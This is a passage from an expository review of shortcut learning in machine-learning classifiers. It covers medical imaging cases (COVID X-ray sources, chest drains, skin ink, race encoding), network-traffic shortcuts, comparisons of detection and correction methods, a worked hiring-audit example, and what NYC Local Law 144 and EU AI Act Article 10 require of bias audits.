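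The skew would have been hard to notice from S here. In the most extreme sets, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, but S was only 0.55 and the correlation 0.22, because 95% of the patients had no pneumonia and were split almost evenly between the hospitals. When one label is rare, as in most screening, the share of that label's cases that have the shortcut attribute is more informative than S.

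### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

During 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of these results because the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from another, so an image's source perfectly predicted its label. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same data, contains no images whose source and label conflict.

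DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data, whose positive and negative images came from the same region, and found a similar loss when they tested those networks on the first dataset.

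Simpler models had the same drop in performance on outside data, which suggests that the networks' complexity did not cause it. The drop also remained when a test counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the image, so it probably did not arise because the published images showed more obvious disease than the Spanish ones.

Attribution maps suggested that the networks sometimes used the lungs but frequently used the left and right markers and the shoulders, and that the image edges also mattered. The researchers tested the markers and shoulders by editing images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray lowered the log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.6 in the positive image and raised them by 13.9 in the negative one. The increase in the negative image multiplies the odds by about a million. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative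 image raised the log-odds by 6.6. As a control, the researchers swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. The edits are strong evidence that the networks relied on these features in the images shown, but they do not give an average effect over many patients.

Testing a network on data from other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray passed through the body, about as well in new hospitals as in those that supplied the training data. If either attribute accompanies COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on it will pass the test. The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. The networks lost half their performance in Spain, which supports this conclusion, but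 the researchers did not measure how much of the remaining half came from such attributes.

### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays taken after treatment. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist found that a network trained on the NIH X-rays used the drain as a shortcut. The radiologist looked through the network's errors and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain.

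The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Patients without a drain have usually not been treated, so the network did worse on the patients whose lives might depend on the diagnosis.

Automatic clustering could have led an auditor to the same finding. When the researchers grouped the positive cases by the network's internal features, drains appeared in 84% of cases in the cluster with few errors and 17% of cases in the cluster with many. The same method failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters contained nearly the same proportions of the subgroups the researchers were looking for.

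The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the classifier relies on drains, because an untreated collapsed lung might also be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In the study's networks, confidence in a collapsed lung was higher when a drain was present, even in patients without the disease.

They also linked the drains to a difference in how well X-ray classifiers perform for men and women. Earlier studies had found this difference even when the training data contained equal numbers of each sex, and researchers had ruled out breast shadows as the explanation. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women, so a classifier that treats drains as a sign of disease should raise more false alarms among men. In the NIH data, 42.8% of the women with a collapsed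 lung had a drain, compared with 49.5% of the men, so the classifier should miss collapsed lungs more often in women.

On a CheXpert test set with the natural distribution of drains, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women. After the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant. They conclude that drains caused much of the gap, although a non-significant result does not rule out a remaining gap. If they are right, a shortcut that is not itself a demographic attribute can still disadvantage a demographic group, and balancing only the number of men and women would not remove the shortcut.

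Olesen and colleagues found a second candidate shortcut by comparing the best and worst clusters for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables were visible in 95% of the images sampled from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. A classifier that used the cables as a shortcut would produce this pattern, but nobody edited the cables out of the images to see whether its predictions changed.

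### Ink on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Dermatologists often mark suspicious spots with violet ink before surgery. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it, which let them run the counterfactual test on real skin instead of generated images.

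The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles when the images had no ink and 58 when they did. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly passed, therefore fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike and left their order largely unchanged. Reporting only the AUROC would have hidden most of the harm, which came from ink pushing the scores of harmless moles above the threshold for flagging.

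Cropping the marked photographs to the mole itself reduced the false alarms to three. That is fewer than on the unmarked photographs, so cropping must have removed other misleading features as well as the ink. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training data may have carried ink more often than moles did, but they give no count.

### Attributes that people cannot see

People could discover the drains and photograph the ink because both are visible. Radiologists generally cannot identify a patient's race from a medical image, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained networks can predict self-reported race. Their AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they still worked on data from other hospitals.

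No simple explanation was found for how the networks recognised race in X-rays. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone-density information made little difference. In most cases, the networks were almost as accurate with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer make out any anatomy.

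These networks had learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes a test closer to an audit, in which the researchers trained a network to detect disease and then trained a probe to predict race from its activations. The probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a network of the same design trained on race from the start. A disease classifier can therefore encode race without anyone intending it to, but the result does not show whether its diagnoses depend on race.

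The finding matters because human review of a classifier's errors, the safeguard that worked in the earlier cases, would not reveal a reliance on race. A radiologist can notice missing drains but could not tell from the images if most of the errors concerned Black patients. Attribution maps would not help much either, since the information about race is spread over the whole image, so an auditor needs a record of each patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier evidence that X-ray classifiers wrongly labeled Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male ones. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* calls this error especially harmful because the patient then goes without treatment. Neither finding shows that the classifiers used race to make those errors.

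The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between groups of patients.

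Networks do use attributes of this kind when researchers deliberately skew the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara and colleagues (2025) trained Alzheimer's classifiers on brain scans skewed by sex or race, then measured the rank correlation between attribution maps for disease and those for the demographic attribute. For a ResNet50, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two sets skewed by sex and 0.32 in one skewed by race. For a transformer, the correlation in the race experiment was 0.08, no different from chance. The same group's OSCAR experiments on X-rays and brain scans also suggest that networks use sex.

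### A test that varies the encoding

Because a classifier can encode an attribute without relying on it, an auditor can test for reliance by changing the encoding and observing the effect. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers for three findings in the NIH X-rays, with the patient's age as the possible shortcut.

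The first step was to measure how much the classifiers encoded age, using linear probes. The probes' predictions were off by 11 to 12 years on average. Always guessing the mean age would be off by 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to predict age was off by 6.4 years. The classifiers therefore encoded some information about age, but much less than the images contain.

They then measured unfairness, in the sense of error rates that change with age. Among patients who have the condition, a logistic regression estimates how the chance of a positive answer depends on age, with slope β₁ per year. A second regression does the same for patients without the condition, with slope β₀. The measure is

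s = (|β₁| + |β₀|)/2.

If s = 0, neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. Over Δa years, the odds of a positive answer change by a factor of roughly e^(sΔa), so s = 0.02 means the odds change by about 22% per decade. The X-ray classifiers had s values between 0.01 and 0.02.

The test adds a second output to the network that predicts age from the same internal features used for the diagnosis. During training, the researchers multiply the age output's influence on those features by an adjustable factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less, as in adversarial training. They trained 125 networks, five with each of 25 factors, and discarded any whose diagnostic AUROC fell below 0.8. If the classifiers rely on age as a shortcut, those that encode more information about age should be less fair.

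Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original pleural effusion data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with the ages matched. They also tested race in a classifier trained on CheXpert to detect an enlarged heart, and age in a classifier of skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that more encoding goes with more unfairness.

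| Condition and attribute | Age difference between classes | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 3 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion and age, larger difference | 11 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion and age, matched | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart and race | – | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne and age | 19 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

For effusion, the test gave the expected results. Unfairness followed the encoding most closely where the researchers had strengthened the association, and did not follow it where they had removed it. Matching the ages did not reduce diagnostic accuracy, which is consistent with the benefits of rebalancing in Müller and Berens's medical experiments.

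The experiment also shows that the encoding of age is, by itself, a poor guide to disparity. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on matched data and 47% per decade for those trained on the more strongly associated data.

Acne was an exception. Patients with acne were much younger than the others, and the classifier encoded age strongly and was considerably worse at recognising acne in older patients. But unfairness did not change systematically with how strongly the classifier encoded age, so removing age information would be the wrong remedy. Brown and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie elsewhere, for example in acne looking different on older skin or in poorer labels.

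However, the evidence that acne differs from effusion is weak. Correlations of 0.18 and 0.22, each from about a hundred networks, could easily come from the same underlying value, although only one is significant at the usual threshold. Training more networks might have made both significant. Brown and colleagues say that the test detects whether shortcut learning is present but does not measure its strength, so a significant result could reflect a small effect.

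To run the test, an auditor needs the training data, the patients' ages or race, and the means to train a hundred or more networks. The test evaluates a way of training on a particular dataset, since the finished classifier is only one member of the family. The result also depends on the intervention changing the encoding over a wide range, which the auditor has to check first.

### Encrypted network traffic

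Similar shortcuts occur in network security. A classifier cannot read the contents of encrypted traffic, so it has to identify the application or malware from the surrounding technical data. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for shortcuts in 19 public datasets of such traffic. For instance, if researchers record each application on its own machine, a classifier can identify the application from the machine's network address.

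The BiasSeeker method ranks the fields of a data packet by how much information each carries about the label, corrected for chance. A person then decides which of the top-ranked fields have no meaningful connection with the label. Network addresses and port numbers ranked high in all three tasks studied.

To see whether classifiers used these fields, the researchers blanked or randomised the addresses and ports in six of the datasets. Accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points in every case, for both a large pretrained network and a simple decision tree. The largest falls were for ransomware, where the pretrained network's accuracy dropped from 39% to 26%. Wang and colleagues state that removing server names also consistently lowered accuracy, but in their own results it sometimes rose.

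These losses measure how much the fields contributed on data from the same source. A company installing a classifier needs to know how badly it would do on another network, which these losses don't measure. One comparison suggests that some fields would transfer poorly. The TCP window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive, had a very different distribution on a fast, stable connection than on a slow, unreliable one, while packet length hardly changed.

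The ranking is based on each field separately, so it could miss a shortcut that combines many weak cues, like the pixels in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment.

### How common the failures are, and how skewed the data

These cases show that shortcuts arise in real data and can cause large errors. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to investigate and publish where they already suspect a fault. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 classifiers because the data looked close to the worst possible. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists further examples, including the model of scanner used, which predicts hip fractures, and rulers in skin photographs, but a list of failures can't give a failure rate without the total number of systems examined. In the study by Zech and colleagues, performance was worse outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons, and differences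 in patients or labelling rules could have contributed.

Published cases could also understate the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that medical audits usually divide patients by recorded categories, such as age or sex, and so miss failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. Clustering images by the network's own features may miss such failures too, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, and the clusters may then fail to separate it.

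A classifier can perform worse on a subgroup without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture classifier that detected 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones. The subtle fractures were rare and hard to see, which is enough to explain the lower detection rate. Performance can also differ between demographic groups because the groups have different diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by testing every group on the same mix of findings and labels.

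The skew that produced a real shortcut is also seldom known. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in their NIH test set, while the share was 43% to 50% in the annotations of NIH data that Olesen and colleagues used. In CheXpert, where annotators also labelled patients without the disease, the shares correspond to S of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women if both labels were equally common. That would be a moderate skew compared with the planted experiments, but the estimate comes from fewer than a thousand annotated cases. Labelling can also contribute to the skew. At Mount Sinai, the software that read the radiology reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, which raised the hospital's recorded pneumonia rate.

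### When the association is medically real

Some of these associations are medical facts. Many diseases are more common in older patients, breast cancer in women, and melanoma in people with light skin. Doctors take such facts into account, and a classifier that ignored them could make more errors. The linear theory shows that when the core feature is noisy, the rule with the lowest average error uses the correlated attribute. On this view, it is a mistake to call age a shortcut, because using it is good statistics.

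In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, DeGrave described a system that infers COVID-19 from a patient's age and said the shortcut was "not wrong per se". But he objected that a doctor expects the finding to come from signs of disease in the X-ray and cannot see that it came from age. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might then count age twice.

Brown and colleagues try to measure shortcut learning, which they define as an effect of the attribute that worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. When they studied race in classifiers that detect an enlarged heart, some networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so relying on race did not improve accuracy. For age and effusion in the original data, reducing how strongly the classifier encoded age made it slightly fairer but also less accurate, so at least some of the information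 removed was useful. The definition leaves the user to decide how much improvement is "considerable", so two hospitals could judge the same classifier differently.

They add that a classifier can make errors even when it relies on a real association. The association with age at the training hospital may not hold where the classifier is used, or the classifier may give age more weight than the evidence in the image justifies. Either problem mainly affects atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. They treat race as a social category and regard almost any use of it in a diagnosis as a likely shortcut.

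Testing a classifier at other hospitals cannot establish whether it relies on a shortcut. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains at many hospitals, so a classifier that detects drains could pass every outside test. But as Zech and colleagues point out, it might then miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. The association between drains and collapsed lungs is medically real but useless for diagnosing untreated patients, which is the classifier's purpose. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view of network traffic, where a server's name can be a reasonable way to identify an application but a poor way to identify malware, because attackers can change the name.

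## Comparisons of detection methods and what an audit can establish

Researchers who propose a detection method usually also choose the test data, the competing methods and the scoring metric, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Delzer and Bender tested one detection method and five correction methods on the same classifiers. They deliberately chose difficult conditions, with strong skew and few images, because medical projects often face both.

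### A comparison with few conflicting images

In the study's five tasks, the classifier predicts hair colour in CelebA (the shortcut is gender), the brightness of a small square (the background's brightness), whether a person is smiling (a watermark's opacity), whether tissue contains breast cancer (a colour cast that differs between two hospitals) and how mature an ovarian follicle is (its size). The follicle images keep their natural skew of 0.82. The other four tasks each have a symmetric and an asymmetric version, in which a conflicting group has only eight training images and two validation images.

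Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes an attribution map for every image and groups similar maps. If a classifier judges some faces by the mouth and others by a watermark, their maps should form separate groups. A person then inspects the groups and identifies how they differ.

SpRAy sorted the squares almost perfectly, but it gave usable groups for only five of the nine datasets. In one set of smiling faces, the conflicting group had ten images. SpRAy assigned 30 images to it, and only six of them belonged there. It never separated the hair-colour images by gender. Automatic clustering almost always failed, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

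The poor result on smiling faces was surprising because the original SpRAy study had also used a watermark as its example. But the conditions were different this time, as every face carried a watermark that varied only in opacity, and there were very few conflicting images.

Some of SpRAy's apparent failures may have been correct detections of shortcuts that the researchers had not planned. It grouped tissue images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy samples, and faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels to check whether these were real shortcuts.

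The correction methods start from the trained classifier. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small balanced set. Group DRO gives the most weight in training to the groups with the highest loss. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the output's sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If the correct answer is the same, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The table shows each classifier's accuracy before correction, averaged over the four groups, and the change in percentage points after each correction. The first four methods were given the true group labels.

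| Task and version | Accuracy before correction (%) | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
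| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD came first on six datasets and second on two, but Bender helped to invent it, so this is not an independent test. CFKD also had a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. DFR had to use images from the original training set, most of which the classifier already classified correctly, although its inventors recommend using new ones. Its small gains here are therefore weak evidence of how it performs with new images. The researchers trained only one classifier per dataset, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

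Scarce validation data also made it hard to choose between corrected classifiers. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search over many settings will find some that get both images right by luck. Errors in SpRAy's labels made this worse. When RR-ClArC used these labels instead of the true ones, its accuracy on the symmetric smiling data fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and the correction made the follicle classifier worse.

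### Rankings of methods that group errors

Tests of slice discovery methods give only a rough ranking. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares four methods on 886 public test settings. The paper's own method came first, usually followed by Domino and then Spotlight. Spotlight ranked above Domino when the errors came from a correlation, which is the case closest to a shortcut.

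*GH-ESD* points out that most such comparisons report only precision, because the share of true slices found depends on how the researchers match them to the discovered ones. A high score therefore means that the groups contain mostly the right images, but an auditor cannot infer from it how many shortcuts the method missed. *HiBug2* (2025) adds that real errors have no agreed division into slices, and that repairing one slice also improved others that overlapped with it, so several suspicious groups may have a single cause.

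Tests of correction methods disagree as well. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024), the methods that did best on one benchmark often did poorly on another. The researchers advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most like the problem at hand, and this seems sensible for detection methods too.

### Judging a diagnosis by the correction

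Many papers avoid the lack of agreed answers by testing whether a diagnosis helps to repair the classifier. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for shortcuts in the activations v that enter a network's last layer. Their method learns a few directions, the columns of a matrix A, and keeps only the part of v that lies along them:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv.

The method chooses the directions so that the last layer, given s alone, predicts "blond" both for blond people and for dark-haired people whom the network misclassifies as blond. These two groups are more likely to have gender in common than hair colour. The method then retrains the last layer to classify held-out images correctly but to do badly when given s alone.

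Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on the chest X-rays of CheXpert, without any group labels. But Zheng and colleagues did not check whether the directions corresponded to gender or race. The penalty still helped on CheXpert when they replaced the learned directions with random ones. On CelebA, retraining the last layer on held-out images with DFR reached 72.2% using only the hair-colour labels. Much of the improvement would therefore have come without correctly identifying the shortcut attributes.

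In the toxic-comment experiment in *UNMASK*, a simple word statistic flagged ten possible shortcuts, all of them insults, and missed all eight identity groups whose mention can act as a shortcut. *UNMASK*'s own patterns covered six of the eight groups. The table shows BERT's worst-group accuracy after two kinds of correction. One of them, product of experts, trains the classifier together with a simple model that is given only the suspected patterns, so that the classifier has to learn other patterns.

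| Suspected patterns | DFR | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Ten insults | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| *UNMASK*'s patterns | 71.8% | 66.0% |

The better diagnosis led to better results with only one of the two corrections, and to worse results with the other. Insults are also good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a list containing no real shortcut improved accuracy by up to ten points.

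A failed correction is equally hard to interpret, because a method can fail even with correct group labels. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric hair-colour data, DFR used the correct gender labels and still left worst-group accuracy below 40%. Better evidence would come from repeating the correction with random groups of the same size, and from checking whether changing the named attribute affects the output less after the correction.

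### What each kind of access allows

How much an auditor can learn also depends on what access the developer provides. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design and the trained model. They argue that the first three cannot establish how a system behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They consider black-box access, which lets the auditor choose inputs and see the outputs, the minimum. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more.

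If a classifier relies on a shortcut attribute, its output changes when that attribute changes, so an auditor who can name the attribute and vary it needs only black-box access. Access to the weights and training data is most useful when nobody knows which attribute to vary.

| Access | Question it can answer | What the auditor must assume | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
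| Outputs on existing examples | Does the classifier make more errors in some groups? | Labels and groups are correct, and each group has enough examples | A group that is harder to classify for other reasons | A shortcut that no test example contradicts |
| Weights | Does the model encode the attribute, and which parts of the input affect the output? | The tool can pick up this kind of shortcut | An attribute that the model encodes but does not use | A shortcut spread over many features or the whole image |
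| Training data | Which attributes accompany the label, and how closely? | Someone has recorded or can describe the attribute | An association that the classifier never learned | A combination of many weak cues |
| Collected or generated counterexamples, with outputs | Does the output change when the attribute changes? | Nothing else relevant changes | An edit that also alters the core feature | An attribute that nobody thought to vary |

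Inspecting the training data alone can raise a false alarm. Every dog recording in Bolaños and colleagues' data contained a clock, but the classifier did not learn to use it. An auditor with more than one kind of access can avoid some of these errors. For example, an auditor who has both the data and the training procedure can train a classifier on balanced data for comparison.

### An audit with a named attribute

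Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort job applications into "qualified" and "unqualified". One recruitment agency screens its candidates and puts every CV into its own template. In the training data, 95% of the qualified applicants have this template and 95% of the unqualified ones do not. If half the applicants are qualified, S is 0.95. The auditor suspects that the classifier relies on the template.

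The audit starts by counting the four groups in the training data, if the developer provides them. The count confirms the skew but says nothing about reliance. The auditor then runs the classifier on 2,000 held-out applications with the same skew. Imagine these results:

| Group | Applications | Classified as qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, agency template | 950 | 931 (98%) |
| Qualified, other format | 50 | 30 (60%) |
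| Unqualified, agency template | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Unqualified, other format | 950 | 19 (2%) |

The classifier is right 96% of the time, so the company may not have noticed a problem. Yet applications using the template are 38 percentage points more likely to succeed, among both qualified and unqualified applicants. With 50 applications in each conflicting group, the margin of error is about 14 points, small enough to rule out chance. But the agency's candidates may differ in other ways. For example, the agency may also rewrite their personal statements.

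The next test separates the effect of the template from the effect of these differences. The auditor takes 400 applications, half from qualified people, and formats each in the agency's template and in two ordinary templates, keeping the text identical. The difference in the classifier's output between the two ordinary templates is the control, since it shows how much the classifier reacts to any change of layout.

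The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as reliance. *UNMASK* requires a statistically significant drop in the probability of the associated label, averaging more than 3 percentage points, when a pattern is removed. It is sensible to also require that the effect clearly exceed the control. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 applications give a margin of error of about 2 points, so the test can detect an effect of that size or slightly larger.

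The size of the effect shows how much of the gap between the groups comes from the agency's template. If the template raises the share classified as qualified by about 38 points, it explains the whole gap. If it raises the share by 10 points, the classifier relies on the template, but most of the gap has another cause, and the personal statements are the next thing to test.

A clean result would mean that, on average, the template itself has little effect on the output of this version of the classifier. Opposite effects for different jobs could still cancel out in the average. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 may barely change even when the log-odds do, so the auditor should also check the log-odds. The classifier may also still recognise the agency by its wording, or rely on something unrelated to the agency.

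The order would be the same for a medical classifier, but the edits are harder to make. Real pairs are better where possible, such as photographs of the same moles before and after someone marked the skin with ink.

### The same audit without a named attribute

If nobody suspects the template, the auditor cannot count the groups or prepare the edits until they have found candidate shortcuts. If the auditor has the training data, a search for patterns that accompany the label would probably find the template, as long as the search covers layout as well as words.

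An auditor can also look for the shortcut in the classifier's errors. The classifier makes 78 errors on the held-out applications, and 39 of them are unqualified people classified as qualified. Of these 39, 20 (51%) have the agency's template, compared with 5% of all unqualified applicants. If the errors had nothing to do with the template, only about two would have it. Someone who read the 39 applications beside a random sample of other unqualified ones could well notice the difference. This would be harder at a higher skew, where fewer of the errors reveal the shortcut.

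*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that detection methods based on a model's performance usually assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature and that some examples lack the shortcut. A template is probably easier to learn than the core feature, but a tone of writing that recruiters like might not be.

Every candidate then needs the same tests as a named attribute, on new applications. A clustering method picks out examples on which the classifier fails, so it exaggerates the problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often do not underperform on the full set of examples that share a cluster's apparent theme. Testing many candidates also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 harmless candidates, each with a 5% false-positive rate, should expect one to look significant.

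If the search finds nothing, the auditor has learned little unless they know how often it misses shortcuts. If they can retrain the classifier, they can estimate this by planting several different shortcuts in copies of the training data at S = 0.95, training a classifier on each copy and repeating the search. Whoever runs the search should not know what the shortcuts are. A search that finds only two of ten planted shortcuts would give little reassurance. Finding all ten would show only that the search works on the kinds of shortcuts someone thought to plant.

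### What New York's bias audits measure

Audits required by law address different questions. New York City enacted Local Law 144 on 11 December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Cen and Alur explain that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public.

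The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, or how highly it scores them. It must also give impact ratios. For a tool that selects people, the ratio is

selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

Neither figure accounts for who was qualified. The ratio can therefore be low without any shortcut if the groups differ in qualifications, and it can be 1 even when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

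The impact ratio can miss a strong shortcut, as the recruitment agency example shows. Suppose half of the new applicants are qualified and half use the template, with no link between the two. Based on the percentages in the table above, the classifier selects 69% of people who use the template and 31% of people who don't. If men and women use the template equally often, the impact ratio is 1. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women use it, the classifier selects 53.8% of the men and 46.2% of the women, and the ratio is 0.86. US employment guidelines have traditionally treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, so neither ratio would raise a warning, even though using the template more than doubles a person's chance of being selected.

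Statistics on protected groups reveal such a shortcut only to the extent that the groups differ in how often they have the attribute. The same would apply to hospital markers and surgical ink in medical images. The statistics can also miss two shortcuts that favour different groups and cancel out. The required categories do not include age or disability, so reliance on either could go unreported.

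Auditors must use records of the tool's actual use unless there are too few, in which case they may use test data, such as artificial applications. They may not infer a missing sex or race, so applicants who did not state theirs are left out of the corresponding figures. Auditors may add tests with edited applications, but the rules do not require them.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city agency responsible has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

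### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act concerns the data rather than the tool's selections. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The requirement covers more than New York's list of groups. For example, a hospital marker that could cause a classifier to miss pneumonia might count as a bias that affects health, although it has nothing to do with race or sex.

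These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery.

Examining the data can reveal the skew, but not whether the classifier relies on the shortcut. Article 10 does not prescribe a test such as the one with edited applications, so a developer could document the agency's template as a possible bias without measuring its effect on the output.

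Orrick notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This should help developers who need to know applicants' race or health to measure accuracy for each group. It does not help with an attribute like the template, which they could legally have recorded but nobody thought to.
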